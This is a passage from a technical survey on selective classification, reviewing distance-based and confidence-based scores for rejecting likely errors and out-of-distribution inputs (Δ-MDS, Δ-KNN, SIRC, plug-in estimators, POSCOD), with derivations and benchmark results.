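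Suppose each input has two properties, u and v. Cats have u = 1, trucks have u = −1, and v is 0 for both. A network can separate the two classes perfectly with the single feature h = u. A dog with u = 1 and v = 5 is far from every cat in the original space, but its feature value is 1, the same as a cat's, so its distance from the training data in feature space is zero. More photographs of cats and trucks would not help, since v would still be useless for telling them apart.

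Li and colleagues produced this situation with real images. They trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, and then showed it dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped heavily, and the Mahalanobis distance separated foreign from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. Confidence scores don't avoid the problem, because the logits are computed from the features. For networks trained on ImageNet, confidence scores were close to chance at distinguishing photographs of striped textures from familiar images.

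To find out how common the problem is, they trained a linear classifier on the features of four ImageNet networks, using examples of both familiar and foreign images. No real detector has that information, yet even this "oracle" could not fully separate the two groups on the harder datasets. They call the remaining error irreducible, which is slightly too strong because the oracle is linear and a curved boundary might do better. A detector can also use features from earlier layers, as Lee and colleagues did, where the network may not yet have discarded the difference.

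The ordinary Mahalanobis distance fell well short of the oracle, so the features often contained useful differences that the distance did not capture. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions that best revealed a given foreign dataset, the AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one dataset made detection worse on others, so choosing them requires knowing in advance which foreign inputs will arrive. The relative distance is meant to remove irrelevant directions using the training data alone, but Li and colleagues conclude that it does not overcome this limit.

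They also question what a distance measures. A Mahalanobis distance is, up to constants, the logarithm of a probability density, and an input can be improbable under the training distribution P without being foreign. In one of their examples, familiar values follow the normal distribution N(0, 1) and foreign ones follow N(2, 1). A value of −3 is three standard deviations from the familiar mean, so a distance rule would probably reject it, even though the familiar distribution is about 3,000 times more likely to produce it than the foreign one. The right decision depends on the ratio of the two densities, but the training data determine only the familiar one.

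A more accurate description of the training data does not necessarily make a better detector. Li and colleagues started with the covariance matrix estimated on ImageNet features and moved it step by step towards the identity matrix, which turns the Mahalanobis distance into the ordinary straight-line distance. With each step, the fit to the training data got worse and detection improved. But Lee and colleagues had found that the Mahalanobis distance worked better than the straight-line distance on CIFAR-10, so neither is better in general.

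Larger models reduce the problem slowly. Models trained on more varied data learn more features, some of which happen to separate foreign inputs from familiar ones, so Li and colleagues recommend extensive pre-training over many classes. But on ImageNet-OOD, whose images were chosen to be close to ImageNet without sharing its classes, even a very large vision transformer pre-trained on internet-scale data had an oracle error above 5%, and the best practical score had a higher error.

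These experiments show that distance scores can fail badly and that the user cannot tell from the training data when they will. They do not show that the scores fail on most foreign inputs, and the detection rates on house numbers and textures are evidence against that. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) identifies a simpler cause for some of the worst published failures. In one widely used near-OOD benchmark, the images meant to be foreign included a class the model had been trained on. Correcting the protocol raised the AUROC from 0.326, far below chance, to 0.911. The paper presents this finding as complementing the work of Li and colleagues rather than rebutting it, because it also measured a gap on its own benchmarks between detectors with and without access to foreign data.

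## Comparing an input with past successes and past errors

A plain distance score treats all training examples alike, so an input surrounded by images that the classifier gets wrong looks as safe as one surrounded by images it gets right. In *Know When to Abstain*, Heng and Soh (2025) split the training data into these two groups and score a new input by how much closer it is to the successes than to the errors. They derive their scores from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a theorem on hypothesis tests.

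### The optimal ratio

Write p_c(x) for the density of the inputs that the classifier labels correctly, and p_w(x) for the density of those it labels wrongly. A selector can fail by rejecting a correct prediction or by accepting a wrong one. The lemma, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933, identifies the best tradeoff. Among all selectors that reject the same share of correct predictions, none accepts fewer wrong ones than the selector that accepts x whenever

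p_c(x) / p_w(x) ≥ t,

with t set to give that share. Equally, at a fixed rate of false acceptance, this selector rejects the fewest correct predictions. The selector can afford to lose only so many correct predictions, so it should first reject inputs where errors are most common relative to successes.

Bayes' rule connects the ratio to the probability of being right. Let r(x) be the probability that the classifier's label for x is correct, π the classifier's overall accuracy, and p(x) the density of all inputs. Then p_c(x) = p(x) · r(x)/π and p_w(x) = p(x) · (1 − r(x))/(1 − π). Dividing one by the other cancels p(x):

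p_c(x) / p_w(x) = [r(x) / (1 − r(x))] · [(1 − π) / π]

The second bracket is the same for every input, so ranking inputs by the ratio gives the same order as ranking them by r(x). For the ideal classifier, r(x) equals p_max, so the rule becomes Chow's. In the bell-curve example, the accuracy is 84.1%, so Chow's threshold of 0.9 corresponds to a ratio of 9 × 0.159/0.841, or 1.7.

Because p(x) cancels, an input's rarity doesn't affect the ratio. At x = 10, far outside the data, the ratio is about 90 million and the optimal selector accepts. In this theory, distance from the data is useful only for estimating the ratio.

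Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2021) stated the optimal rule in *DOCTOR* as a ratio of the error density to the success density, and used Bayes' rule to turn it into a threshold on the probability of error. Heng and Soh therefore overstate the novelty of their later work when they say they are the first to define optimal selective classification through the lemma.

### Confidence scores as estimates of the ratio

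Heng and Soh show that if a classifier is calibrated, its softmax score ranks inputs in the same order as the ratio and is therefore optimal. Calibration usually means that, of all the inputs with a score of 0.8, 80% are classified correctly, but this condition is too weak for the result. For example, if 70% of inputs belong to class A, a classifier that always gives A a probability of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, but its score is the same for every input and so cannot rank them. The proof in their appendix uses the stronger condition that the score equals r(x) for each input.

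*Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) introduced the raw-logit margin, or RLog, which is the largest logit minus the second largest. It equals log(s₁/s₂), where s₁ and s₂ are the two largest softmax values. With two classes, s₂ = 1 − s₁, so the margin is the logarithm of the odds that the classifier assigns to its own answer. With more classes, the margin approximates these log odds only when the remaining classes have little probability compared with the second. A practical advantage of the margin is that it ranks inputs in the same order after all logits are divided by a constant, a common way to correct overconfidence. With three or more classes, this division can change how the softmax score ranks them.

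### Two new distance scores

The new scores estimate the ratio from the features h(x), without relying on the classifier's probabilities. The first, Δ-MDS, uses two Mahalanobis distances. Its user computes class means and a shared covariance matrix from the correctly classified training examples, and another set from the misclassified ones. If M_right(x) and M_wrong(x) are the distances to the nearest class mean in each group, the score is

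Δ-MDS(x) = M_wrong(x) − M_right(x).

If each group follows one normal distribution, this difference equals 2 log(p_c/p_w) plus a constant, so it gives the optimal ranking. With many classes, each group is a mixture of normal distributions, and the nearest mean among the successes may belong to a different class from the nearest mean among the errors. The proof does not cover that case.

The second score, Δ-KNN, uses nearest neighbours. Let u_k(x) be the distance to the k-th nearest correctly classified example and v_k(x) the distance to the k-th nearest misclassified one. Then

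Δ-KNN(x) = log v_k(x) − log u_k(x).

The k-th neighbour is closer where examples are denser, so its distance can be used to estimate density. With N examples in d dimensions, the estimate is k/(NV), where V is the volume of a ball centred on the input that just reaches the k-th neighbour. V is proportional to the distance to the power d. The estimated odds that the prediction is correct are therefore (v_k/u_k)^d, where u_k is the distance to the k-th nearest success and v_k is the distance to the k-th nearest error. The score resembles the Trust Score, which compares the predicted class with the other classes instead of successes with errors. In practice, Heng and Soh average the log-distances to all k nearest neighbours, which worked slightly better.

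We can add two errors to the eight correctly classified training images from the earlier example. The classifier labels an image of class B at (2, 0) as A, and an image of class A at (4, 0) as B. With k = 1 and natural logarithms, four test points have the following scores.

| Test point | Nearest success | Nearest error | Nearest training image | Δ-KNN | Estimated odds of being correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
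| (0, 2) | 1.00 | 2.83 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 8 to 1 |
| (3, 0) | 2.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.04 | 1 to 8 |
| (12, 0) | 5.39 | 8.00 | 5.39 | 0.40 | 2.2 to 1 |
| (0, 10) | 8.06 | 10.20 | 8.06 | 0.24 | 1.6 to 1 |

The plain neighbour distance gives (0, 2) and (3, 0) the same score, because each is 1 away from the nearest training image. Δ-KNN separates them, since one is next to a success and the other is between two errors. With ten images, the odds are only a rough illustration. In a real network they would be meaningless and only the ranking would be usable, because in 1,000 dimensions a distance ratio of 1.01 would give odds of about 21,000 to 1.

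Heng and Soh also multiply a confidence score by a weight λ, which brings it to a similar size as a distance score, and add the two. They prove that the sum is optimal if the true densities are products of the densities behind the two scores. This assumption is convenient and hard to check. If both scores already gave the optimal ranking, adding them would not change it, so any gain from the sum is evidence that at least one score is not optimal.

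### Results on images and reviews

The image experiments use three networks. Two of them, EVA and a ResNet-50, learned the ImageNet classes from labelled images. The third is a version of CLIP, a vision-language model that learns to match images with captions. It classifies an image by comparing it with a short description of each class. For CLIP's confidence scores, these descriptions specify a "clear and clean photo", so sketches and damaged images should match them less well.

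The test sets mix ordinary ImageNet images with shifted images of the same classes. ImageNet-V2 is a newly collected test set, ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings, and ImageNet-C contains images with blur, noise, weather effects or digital distortion, which are applied at the highest strength in these tests. Heng and Soh tested CLIP on three more sets that cover only some of the classes: artistic renditions, photographs chosen because networks misclassify them, and the household objects of ObjectNet.

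The table shows the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), averaged over ImageNet alone and its mixtures with V2, Sketch and C. AURC is the selective risk averaged over all coverages, so lower is better. In units of 0.01, the 1,000 images with 65 errors in the first section would give an AURC of 6.5 for a random score and about 0.2 for a perfect one.

| Score | CLIP | EVA | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
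| Softmax | 11.5 | 5.43 | 16.5 |
| Raw-logit margin | 7.39 | 4.11 | 16.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 13.9 | 5.60 | 39.9 |
| k-th neighbour | 13.1 | 5.56 | 36.4 |
| Δ-MDS | 7.81 | 4.18 | 21.1 |
| Δ-KNN | 7.32 | 4.31 | 25.3 |
| Δ-MDS + margin | 6.51 | 3.86 | 15.8 |
| Δ-KNN + margin | 6.43 | 4.00 | 16.0 |

Comparing an input with both past successes and past errors lowers the area relative to plain distance, by 44% for CLIP and by more than 20% for EVA. On ResNet-50, plain Mahalanobis distance ranks inputs hardly better than chance, and Δ-MDS cuts the area almost in half.

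The gain over confidence is much smaller. Used alone, the new distances roughly match the margin for CLIP, do slightly worse for EVA and do clearly worse for ResNet-50. Combining them with the margin gives the best averages, but the improvement over the margin alone is 13% for CLIP, 6% for EVA and 2% for ResNet-50. For CLIP, the best combination looks far better than the softmax score, but about four-fifths of that difference comes from replacing the softmax score with the margin, which requires no distances. The tables have no error bars, so the smallest differences may be noise. On the sketches, ResNet-50 does best with the plain softmax score, at 23.4 against 24.1 for the better combination, which is an exception to the claim that the new methods consistently beat the baselines.

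Results were similar in the text experiment, which used Amazon product reviews from a shifted test set. The softmax score of DistilBERT, a small language model, gave 13.9, plain Mahalanobis distance gave 22.2, and Δ-MDS gave 14.4. Combining Δ-MDS with the softmax score gave 13.6.

These results differ from those of *ShiftGuard*, where adding distance to confidence made the ranking worse. A likely reason is that *ShiftGuard* measured distance only to successes, so its score contained no direct information about where the errors were. Shifted test images do not explain the difference, because adding Δ-KNN to the margin lowers the area for CLIP from 4.83 to 3.98 on ordinary ImageNet images alone.

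### Enough errors to learn from

Estimating p_w requires labelled examples that the classifier gets wrong, and a good classifier makes few errors. Suppose a network with 512 features misclassifies 0.1% of 50,000 training images in ten classes, which is 50 errors, or about five per class. A shared covariance matrix for 512 features is invertible only if it is estimated from at least 522 errors, so Δ-MDS cannot be computed here without further assumptions. A good estimate would need many more errors. The few training errors of an overfitted network may also be mislabelled or bizarre images that have little in common with its errors on new data.

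CLIP avoids most of this problem because it was not fitted to the ImageNet labels. It is right on about 80% of the ImageNet test images, so it should make plenty of errors on the training images too. Heng and Soh also tested the scores with less labelled data. With 1% of the training images, Δ-KNN plus the margin reached 4.58 on ImageNet, still better than 4.83 for the margin alone. With 0.1%, or roughly one image per class, it reached 4.81, almost no improvement over the margin. If CLIP errs equally often on the training images, that 0.1% contains only about 200 to 300 errors. Δ-MDS plus the margin was much worse with 1% of the images, at 10.5, but reached 4.19 with 10%. The experiment shows that Δ-KNN can work with a few thousand errors from a model like CLIP, but it does not test a classifier that has nearly memorized its training set.

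*Probing Network Decisions* (2025) also ran short of errors to learn from. It trained a second network to recognize a classifier's errors from the classifier's hidden features, and found the relationship hard to learn because errors were so rare. *DOCTOR* avoids this problem by using no examples of errors. One of its two scores is 1 − Σ_k s_k², the probability that two labels drawn at random from the softmax output differ. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, trained a second network to predict the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. Every training image has such a value, including the correctly classified ones, so the second network has more to learn from than if each image were only labeled right or wrong.

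*A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection* (Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues, 2023) describes another way to learn from errors, which requires estimating far fewer numbers. Dadalto and colleagues give each pair of classes a weight d_ij and compute the score Σ_i Σ_j d_ij · s_i · s_j, where s_i is the probability the network assigns to class i. A pair gets a high weight if the network tends to split its probability between those two classes when it is wrong. Ten classes require only 45 weights, and they report that hundreds or a few thousand held-out examples are enough. At a threshold that keeps 95% of correct predictions, their score accepted the fewest errors in 11 of 20 experiments, though the AUROC was similar for all methods.

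### When the test distribution changes

The lemma applies to the densities of successes and errors at test time, but the new scores estimate them from training data. Covariate shift changes p(x) but not r(x), so the exact ratio still ranks inputs in the same order.

Among the accepted scans at the first hospital, the ratio is 1.9 for clear scans and 0.17 for grainy ones. At the second hospital, the ratios are 9.9 and 0.90. Both are about 5 times as high as at the first, so clear scans still rank first. But if the selector keeps accepting both kinds of scan, the selective risk rises, so the guarantee on the error rate does not carry over to the second hospital.

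Estimates of the ratio have no such protection, because they depend mostly on the formula where training examples are sparse. As an input moves away from all the data, its distances to the nearest success and the nearest error become almost equal, so Δ-KNN approaches zero. In the ten-image example, the point (0, 100) scores 0.02, which is better than the 1-to-8 point between the two errors. Δ-MDS can instead give large positive or negative scores far from the data. With a single feature, both means at 0, and variances of 1 for successes and 4 for errors, a value of 10 scores 25 − 100 = −75. If the variances are swapped, it scores +75. The selector can therefore firmly accept or reject inputs it has no data on because of a modest difference in spread near the centre. *KMM-CP* (2026) describes a related problem with the ratio of test density to training density, whose estimate can grow without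 limit where training data are sparse.

The features cause another difficulty because a photograph and a drawing may have the same feature vector but different chances of being classified correctly. The probability of a correct classification given only the features then depends on the proportion of drawings, so it can change under covariate shift even though r(x) does not.

In the experiments, the ranking stayed about as good when sketches or corrupted images were added to the ImageNet test images. For CLIP with Δ-KNN and the margin, a normalized version of the area, where 0 is a perfect ranking and 1 is a random one, was 0.187 on ImageNet, 0.196 with the sketches added, and 0.175 with the corrupted images added. The unnormalized area rose from 3.98 to 6.13 with the sketches and 11.3 with the corrupted images, because the classifier made more errors. These mixed test sets still contain the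 ordinary ImageNet images, so they are easier than a complete change of distribution.

Heng and Soh argue that the pair (p_c, p_w) covers every kind of shift without distinguishing between them. The definition does cover unknown classes, since an image from one has r(x) = 0, but the training data contain no such images from which to estimate p_w. The scores still worked on them. When Heng and Soh mixed ImageNet with images of other classes from four datasets, the average area for EVA was 8.20 with the softmax score, 6.80 with the margin, 6.60 with plain Mahalanobis distance and 5.70 with Δ-MDS. Plain distance did slightly better than the margin here, though it had done worse on shifted images of known classes, and adding the margin to Δ-MDS no longer helped.

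## Rejecting likely errors and foreign inputs with one rule

A selector can use past errors and also estimate how likely an input is to be foreign. Selective classification with OOD data, or SCOD, combines this estimate with the probability of an error to make a single decision about whether to reject the input. For example, a classifier of pet breeds should reject both a blurred photograph that could show either of two breeds and a photograph of a car.

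Xia and Bouganis, in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022), describe the test inputs as a mixture. A share α comes from the training distribution p_in, and the rest comes from p_out, a distribution of inputs that belong to none of the training classes. In SCOD, only inputs from outside the training classes count as OOD, so a drawing of a known class does not.

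An accepted input has a loss of 0 if the classifier labels it correctly, β if it is familiar but mislabelled, and 1 − β if it is foreign. The selective risk is the average loss over accepted inputs. At β = 0.5 the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, and at β = 0.1 accepting a foreign input is nine times as bad as accepting a mislabelled familiar one. The user can choose β, but α depends on which inputs arrive after release.

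### The best rule

For an input x, let e(x) be the probability that the classifier mislabels x if x is familiar. From here on, let r(x) be the density ratio p_out(x)/p_in(x), which is high where foreign inputs are common relative to familiar ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x is foreign is

q(x) = (1 − α) · r(x) / (α + (1 − α) · r(x)),

and the expected cost of accepting x is

cost(x) = q(x) · (1 − β) + (1 − q(x)) · β · e(x).

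If the selector has to accept a fixed share of inputs, it should accept the ones with the lowest expected loss, because replacing an accepted input with a rejected one that has a lower expected loss always lowers the average. The table gives the expected losses of three inputs for α = β = 0.5.

| Largest class probability | r | Probability of being foreign | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 9% | 0.068 |
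| 0.60 | 0.1 | 9% | 0.227 |
| 0.99 | 20 | 95% | 0.476 |

A confidence score would accept the third input first, whereas the best rule rejects it first.

*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) proves that confidence can be misleading in this way even when the foreign inputs are one class missing from training. Suppose an animal has a 9% probability of being a cat, 1% of being a dog and 90% of being a fox. A perfect classifier trained only on cats and dogs gives "cat" a probability of 90%. If a second animal has a 60% probability of being a cat and 40% of being a dog, the same classifier gives "cat" only 60%. Any confidence threshold that accepts the second animal also accepts the first, which is probably a fox.

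The condition cost(x) ≤ t can be rearranged into

e(x) + μ · r(x) ≤ λ, with μ = (1 − α)(1 − β − t)/(αβ) and λ = t/β.

The selector therefore draws a straight line in the plane of e and r. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, show that other statements of the problem lead to a rule of the same form. They compare three:

- The user assigns a cost to each kind of mistake and to each kind of rejection, and minimizes the expected total.
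- The user sets a minimum share of familiar inputs to accept and a maximum share of foreign ones, and minimizes the error rate among the accepted familiar inputs.
- The user sets the same minimum, but replaces the limit on foreign inputs with a minimum precision, which is the share of accepted inputs that are familiar.

Only μ and λ differ, apart from possible random choices for inputs exactly on the line. When μ = 0, the rule is Chow's rule, and as μ grows, it approaches OOD detection based only on the density ratio.

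In a synthetic example, Franc and colleagues required the selector to accept at least 70% of familiar inputs and at most 20% of foreign ones. The error probability alone could not meet both limits. The density ratio alone gave an error rate of 15.7% among accepted familiar inputs, and the best combination of the two scores gave 13.3%. Two common measures disagreed on which single score was better. The density ratio had the higher AUROC for OOD detection (0.88 versus 0.76), but the error probability had the higher OSCR (0.86 versus 0.82), a measure that also depends on whether accepted labels are correct.

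### Why a better OOD detector can be a worse selector

An OOD detector should accept every familiar input, including those the classifier gets wrong. In SCOD, rejecting a familiar input does no harm if the classifier would have mislabeled it. A change to the score can therefore improve OOD detection but worsen SCOD, or the reverse.

The energy score, log Σ_k exp(z_k), is a common OOD score that depends on the overall level of the logits. It is 4.1 for logits of 4, 1 and 0, and −95.9 for logits of −96, −99 and −100, although the softmax score is the same for both. But it is 10.6 for logits of 10, 9.9 and 0, where two classes are almost tied and the softmax score is only 0.52. A classifier that rejects inputs with low energy scores can therefore accept an ambiguous input and reject a clear one if the ambiguous input has higher logits.

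Xia and Bouganis trained a ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet classes, with an error rate of 19%, and tested it on nine sets of foreign images. The table shows how many mistakes are accepted with each score when 95% of the correct predictions are accepted. ViM combines energy with the residual, which is the length of the part of the feature vector outside the main directions in which familiar features vary. SIRC, Xia and Bouganis's own method, here combines softmax entropy with the residual.

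| Score | Errors accepted | Foreign images accepted, average | Foreign images of similar classes accepted | Random noise images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 52.1% | 43.3% | 59.7% | 56.8% |
| Energy | 69.8% | 35.3% | 68.7% | 29.1% |
| ViM | 78.1% | 38.1% | 80.3% | 0.3% |
| SIRC | 54.0% | 30.1% | 58.9% | 4.9% |

Energy and ViM accept fewer foreign images than the softmax score on average, but they also accept many more errors. The best score therefore depends on the share of foreign images. For 1,000 familiar and 1,000 foreign images, these rates imply that the softmax score accepts about 99 errors and 433 foreign images (532 mistakes), while energy accepts 133 and 353 (486 mistakes). With only 100 foreign images, the softmax score accepts 142 mistakes and energy 168. At this threshold, if both kinds of mistake count equally, the two scores do equally well when about 30% of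 inputs are foreign.

The usual test of OOD detection also penalizes scores that are good at finding errors. Suppose 190 of 1,000 familiar images are misclassified, and a score ranks all 190 below every correct prediction. To accept 95% of the familiar images, the selector must accept 140 of these errors, along with any foreign images that score as high. If a score mixes errors with correct predictions, the selector can reach 95% with a stricter threshold and accept fewer foreign images. This effect explained most of the energy score's apparent advantage over the softmax score on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. The two scores were about equally good at separating foreign images from correctly classified familiar ones.

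### Softmax confidence with a second score

SIRC, short for softmax information retaining combination, follows the softmax ranking unless a second score gives strong evidence that the input is foreign. Let S₁ be a confidence score with maximum S_max, and let S₂ be a score that tends to be lower for foreign inputs. The combined score is

C = −(S_max − S₁) · (1 + exp(−b(S₂ − a))),

and the selector accepts inputs with a high C. Xia and Bouganis set a to three standard deviations below the mean of S₂ on familiar data, and b to one divided by the standard deviation. No foreign images are necessary.

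If S₁ is the largest softmax probability, S_max is 1 and the first factor is the estimated probability of an error. The second factor multiplies this by 1.05 if S₂ is average, by 2 if S₂ is three standard deviations below average, and by 21 if it is six below. When S₂ is above average, the second factor barely changes, so C ranks most familiar images almost exactly as S₁ does.

The second scores are useless for finding errors. With the ResNet-50, the sum of the absolute feature values and the residual each separated errors from correct predictions with an AUROC of only 48%. Adding such a score to the confidence would disturb the ranking. On colonoscopy images, where the residual did worse than chance, adding it to energy, as ViM does, raised the share of these foreign images that were accepted from 14% to 45%. Using SIRC to combine the residual with softmax entropy raised the share only from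 17.6% to 18.1%.

The multiplication also limits what SIRC can reject. An input with a confidence of 0.6 and an average S₂ gets a product of 0.4 × 1.05, or 0.42. An input with a confidence of 0.99 and an S₂ six standard deviations below average gets only 0.01 × 21, or 0.21, so SIRC rejects it only after the less confident input. At a confidence of exactly 1 the product is zero, and SIRC accepts the input first however foreign it looks. The best rule adds e and μ · r, so when μ is positive, a high enough density ratio always leads to rejection.

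### Estimating the two quantities

A plug-in estimator replaces the unknown e(x) and r(x) in the best rule with estimates. Narasimhan and colleagues propose two versions. The black-box version needs no foreign data. It takes any confidence score and OOD score the user already has, treats the inverse of the OOD score as an estimate of r(x), and adds the two parts with suitable weights. They prove that its excess loss is small if both estimates are accurate.

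An ordinary OOD score may rank inputs well even if its values are far from the density ratio, but a sum depends on those values as well as their order. The ImageNet results are consistent with this concern. Narasimhan and colleagues used test sets that were half foreign and counted an accepted foreign image as three times as bad as an error. The black-box estimator had the lowest average risk on five of eight foreign datasets when it used the residual as its OOD score, but it did worse than the plain softmax score on all eight when it used the sum of absolute feature values.

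The second version learns the density ratio from two samples, labelled familiar inputs and an unlabelled mixture that the system has collected in use. A second output of the network learns to tell the samples apart, which yields an estimate of p_mix/p_in, where p_mix is the density of the mixture. If a share π of the mixture is familiar, then

p_mix(x)/p_in(x) = π + (1 − π) · r(x).

Solving for r(x) gives the ratio that the rule needs. For example, if π = 0.9 and the network estimates p_mix/p_in at 2.9, then r = (2.9 − 0.9)/0.1 = 20. Inputs that are certainly familiar have r = 0, so their value of p_mix/p_in gives π. The user doesn't have to label any foreign inputs or know their share.

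For a network trained on CIFAR-100, the learned version gave the lowest risk on five of seven datasets when 10% of the mixture consisted of foreign images from the same dataset as the foreign images in the test. The black-box version with the feature sum did best on the sixth and essentially tied for best on the seventh.

Franc, Paplham and Prusa, in *SCOD* (2024), estimate the ratio similarly, with a method called POSCOD. They correct an error in earlier uses of logistic regression for this task. An ordinary logistic curve can assign an input a probability of 1 of coming from the labelled familiar sample, but the true probability must be lower if the unlabelled sample also contains familiar inputs. If the two samples are the same size and half of the unlabelled one is foreign, the highest possible probability is 2/3. POSCOD adds a parameter for this maximum and uses it to estimate the share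 of foreign inputs.

The best selector minimizes a weighted sum of the error rate among accepted familiar inputs and the share of foreign inputs accepted, while accepting at least a share T of familiar inputs. It ranks inputs by e + μr, where μ = wT/(1 − w) and w is the weight on foreign inputs. With w = 0.5 and T = 0.9, the score is e + 0.9r.

The table shows their results for an ImageNet classifier, measured by the weighted risk averaged over all values of T. Lower values are better. SSB-hard and NINCO contain images close to the ImageNet classes.

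| Selector | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax alone | 17.5 | 13.6 | 9.4 | 12.2 | 11.1 |
| POSCOD ratio alone | 14.3 | 16.7 | 12.7 | 13.2 | 15.7 |
| SIRC with POSCOD ratio | 14.3 | 12.7 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 9.8 |
| Linear rule with POSCOD ratio | 6.4 | 7.4 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 6.5 |

Combining the two quantities by the linear rule roughly halves the risk, but the comparison with the softmax score is uneven because POSCOD learned from unlabelled images of the same foreign dataset it later had to reject. Without such images, the linear rule has no consistent advantage. Using existing OOD scores, the best SIRC variant beat the best linear combination on SSB-hard (17.0 against 17.4) and NINCO (13.0 against 13.4), but did worse on the other three datasets. The theorem guarantees that the linear rule is best for the true e and r, but doesn't establish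 which combination is best for two imperfect scores.

### New classes and altered images together

SCOD leaves out covariate shift, such as altered images of known classes. A selector that rejects everything unusual would discard many correct answers on these images. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) treats errors on ordinary inputs, altered inputs and inputs from new classes as one problem. It counts every input from a new class as an error and evaluates a score by selective risk over the whole test set.

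The raw-logit margin does not explicitly measure how foreign an input is, but it can still reject inputs from new classes if none of the known classes scores clearly higher than the others. In a simulation with four classes, the margin rejected points near the boundaries between classes, whereas the softmax score tended to reject points near the centre. The points the margin accepted all lay some distance from a boundary, so a small shift would not change their labels.

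The experiments with the EVA network mixed 50,000 ImageNet images with 17,256 images from new classes, and then added 950,000 corrupted ImageNet images. The table gives the average selective risk, in percent, over all coverages and over coverages up to 10%, where only the most trusted predictions remain.

| Score | With new classes, all coverages | With new classes, up to 10% | With both shifts, all coverages | With both shifts, up to 10% |
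|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw-logit margin | 11.7 | 1.0 | 5.4 | 0.3 |
| Softmax | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.6 | 5.2 |
| SIRC | 13.7 | 15.8 | 6.5 | 4.6 |
| Nearest neighbours | 10.8 | 1.2 | 7.2 | 1.2 |
| Energy | 18.1 | 27.3 | 11.8 | 14.1 |

Many of this network's predictions with the highest softmax scores were wrong, and replacing the softmax score with the margin removed most of those mistakes. Nearest neighbours did slightly better than the margin over all coverages with new classes alone, but worse once corrupted images were added. The last two columns mostly measure performance on corrupted images, because new classes make up less than 2% of that test set.

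The margin did not have this advantage on every task. On wildlife photographs from new locations, the average risk was 10.0 for the margin and 10.1 for the softmax score. On product reviews from new users, it was 14.2 for the margin and 14.0 for the softmax score. Neither test included new classes. The margin takes little computation and is a sensible default, but it cannot detect the probable fox in the earlier example, because the logits for cat and dog differ.

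### Separate thresholds for errors and foreign inputs

*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) uses separate thresholds for the OOD score and the confidence score, and accepts an input only if it passes both. This rule is easy to understand and doesn't need the scores to share a scale, but it can make worse decisions than the straight line when e and r are known. For example, with a limit of 0.3 on each and α = β = 0.5, the selector accepts an input with e = 0.3 and r = 0.3, whose expected cost is 0.23, but rejects one with e = 0.31 and r = 0, whose expected cost is 0.155.

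They judge such a pair of scores by two measures, DS-F1 and DS-AURC. DS-F1 is the highest F1 score that any pair of thresholds achieves. The F1 score is 2 · precision · recall/(precision + recall), where precision is the share of accepted inputs that are familiar and correctly labelled, and recall is the share of familiar inputs that are accepted and correctly labelled. DS-AURC is the lowest selective risk available at each coverage of familiar inputs, averaged over all coverages.

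Adding a second score cannot worsen either measure, because a user could set the second threshold so low that it rejects nothing. The finding that two scores consistently match or beat one therefore does not by itself show that the second score helps. The size of the gain is more informative. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, the best second score raised F1 from 57.0% to 59.2% on foreign images very unlike the training data, and from 67.4% to 67.7% on similar ones. For an ImageNet transformer, adding Mahalanobis distance to the softmax score lowered the average risk from 9.8% to 7.7% on very different images, and from 24.1% to 22.6% on similar ones.

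These figures use thresholds chosen on the test images. In a more realistic check, Li, Sha and colleagues chose the thresholds using CIFAR-10 as the foreign data and tested on handwritten digits from MNIST. Their OOD score was ReAct, which limits unusually large feature values before computing the logits.

| Selector | F1, thresholds from validation data | F1, thresholds from the test data |
|---|---|---|
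| Softmax only | 24.4% | 27.2% |
| ReAct only | 24.9% | 30.3% |
| Both | 26.0% | 31.9% |

The second score still improved performance by 1.1 percentage points over ReAct alone. But choosing both thresholds without knowing the foreign data lowered performance by 5.9 points. A single ReAct threshold chosen on the digits did better than two thresholds chosen on CIFAR-10.

The same experiments also retested SIRC and the black-box plug-in estimator. On CIFAR-100, SIRC lowered the average risk on very different images from 36.8% to about 35%. On the ImageNet transformer, the softmax score had an average risk of 9.8%, compared with 10.2% to 11.9% for the four SIRC variants and 10.2% and 10.3% for the two plug-in variants. SIRC did not show the robustness on this model that Xia and Bouganis had found on convolutional networks.

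Better training helped more than a second score. The SURE+ recipe combines stronger image augmentation with weight averaging and an optimizer designed to find flat minima. It raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77.3% to 81.7%. With the softmax score alone, F1 rose from 67.4% to 70.7% on foreign images similar to the training data and from 57.0% to 61.4% on very different ones. Some of this gain reflects the higher accuracy.

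### An unknown share of unknown inputs

The best rule requires α and p_out, and nobody knows either in advance. In the three-input example, half of all inputs were foreign. If only 1% are, the expected costs become 0.025, 0.200 and 0.088, and the selector should reject the ambiguous input before the one with r = 20. These two inputs switch order when about 3% of all inputs are foreign.

Some formulations avoid α, the share of familiar inputs in the mixture. A selector can accept at least 70% of familiar inputs and at most 20% of foreign ones whatever α is. But the proportion of accepted inputs that are foreign still depends on α. With this selector, it can reach 22% if half of all inputs are foreign and 72% if 90% are. The weight w in the 2024 formulation raises the same difficulty. A user who wants the fewest accepted mistakes in total needs μ = (1 − α)/α, which is 1 when half of the inputs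 are foreign and about 0.01 when 1% are.

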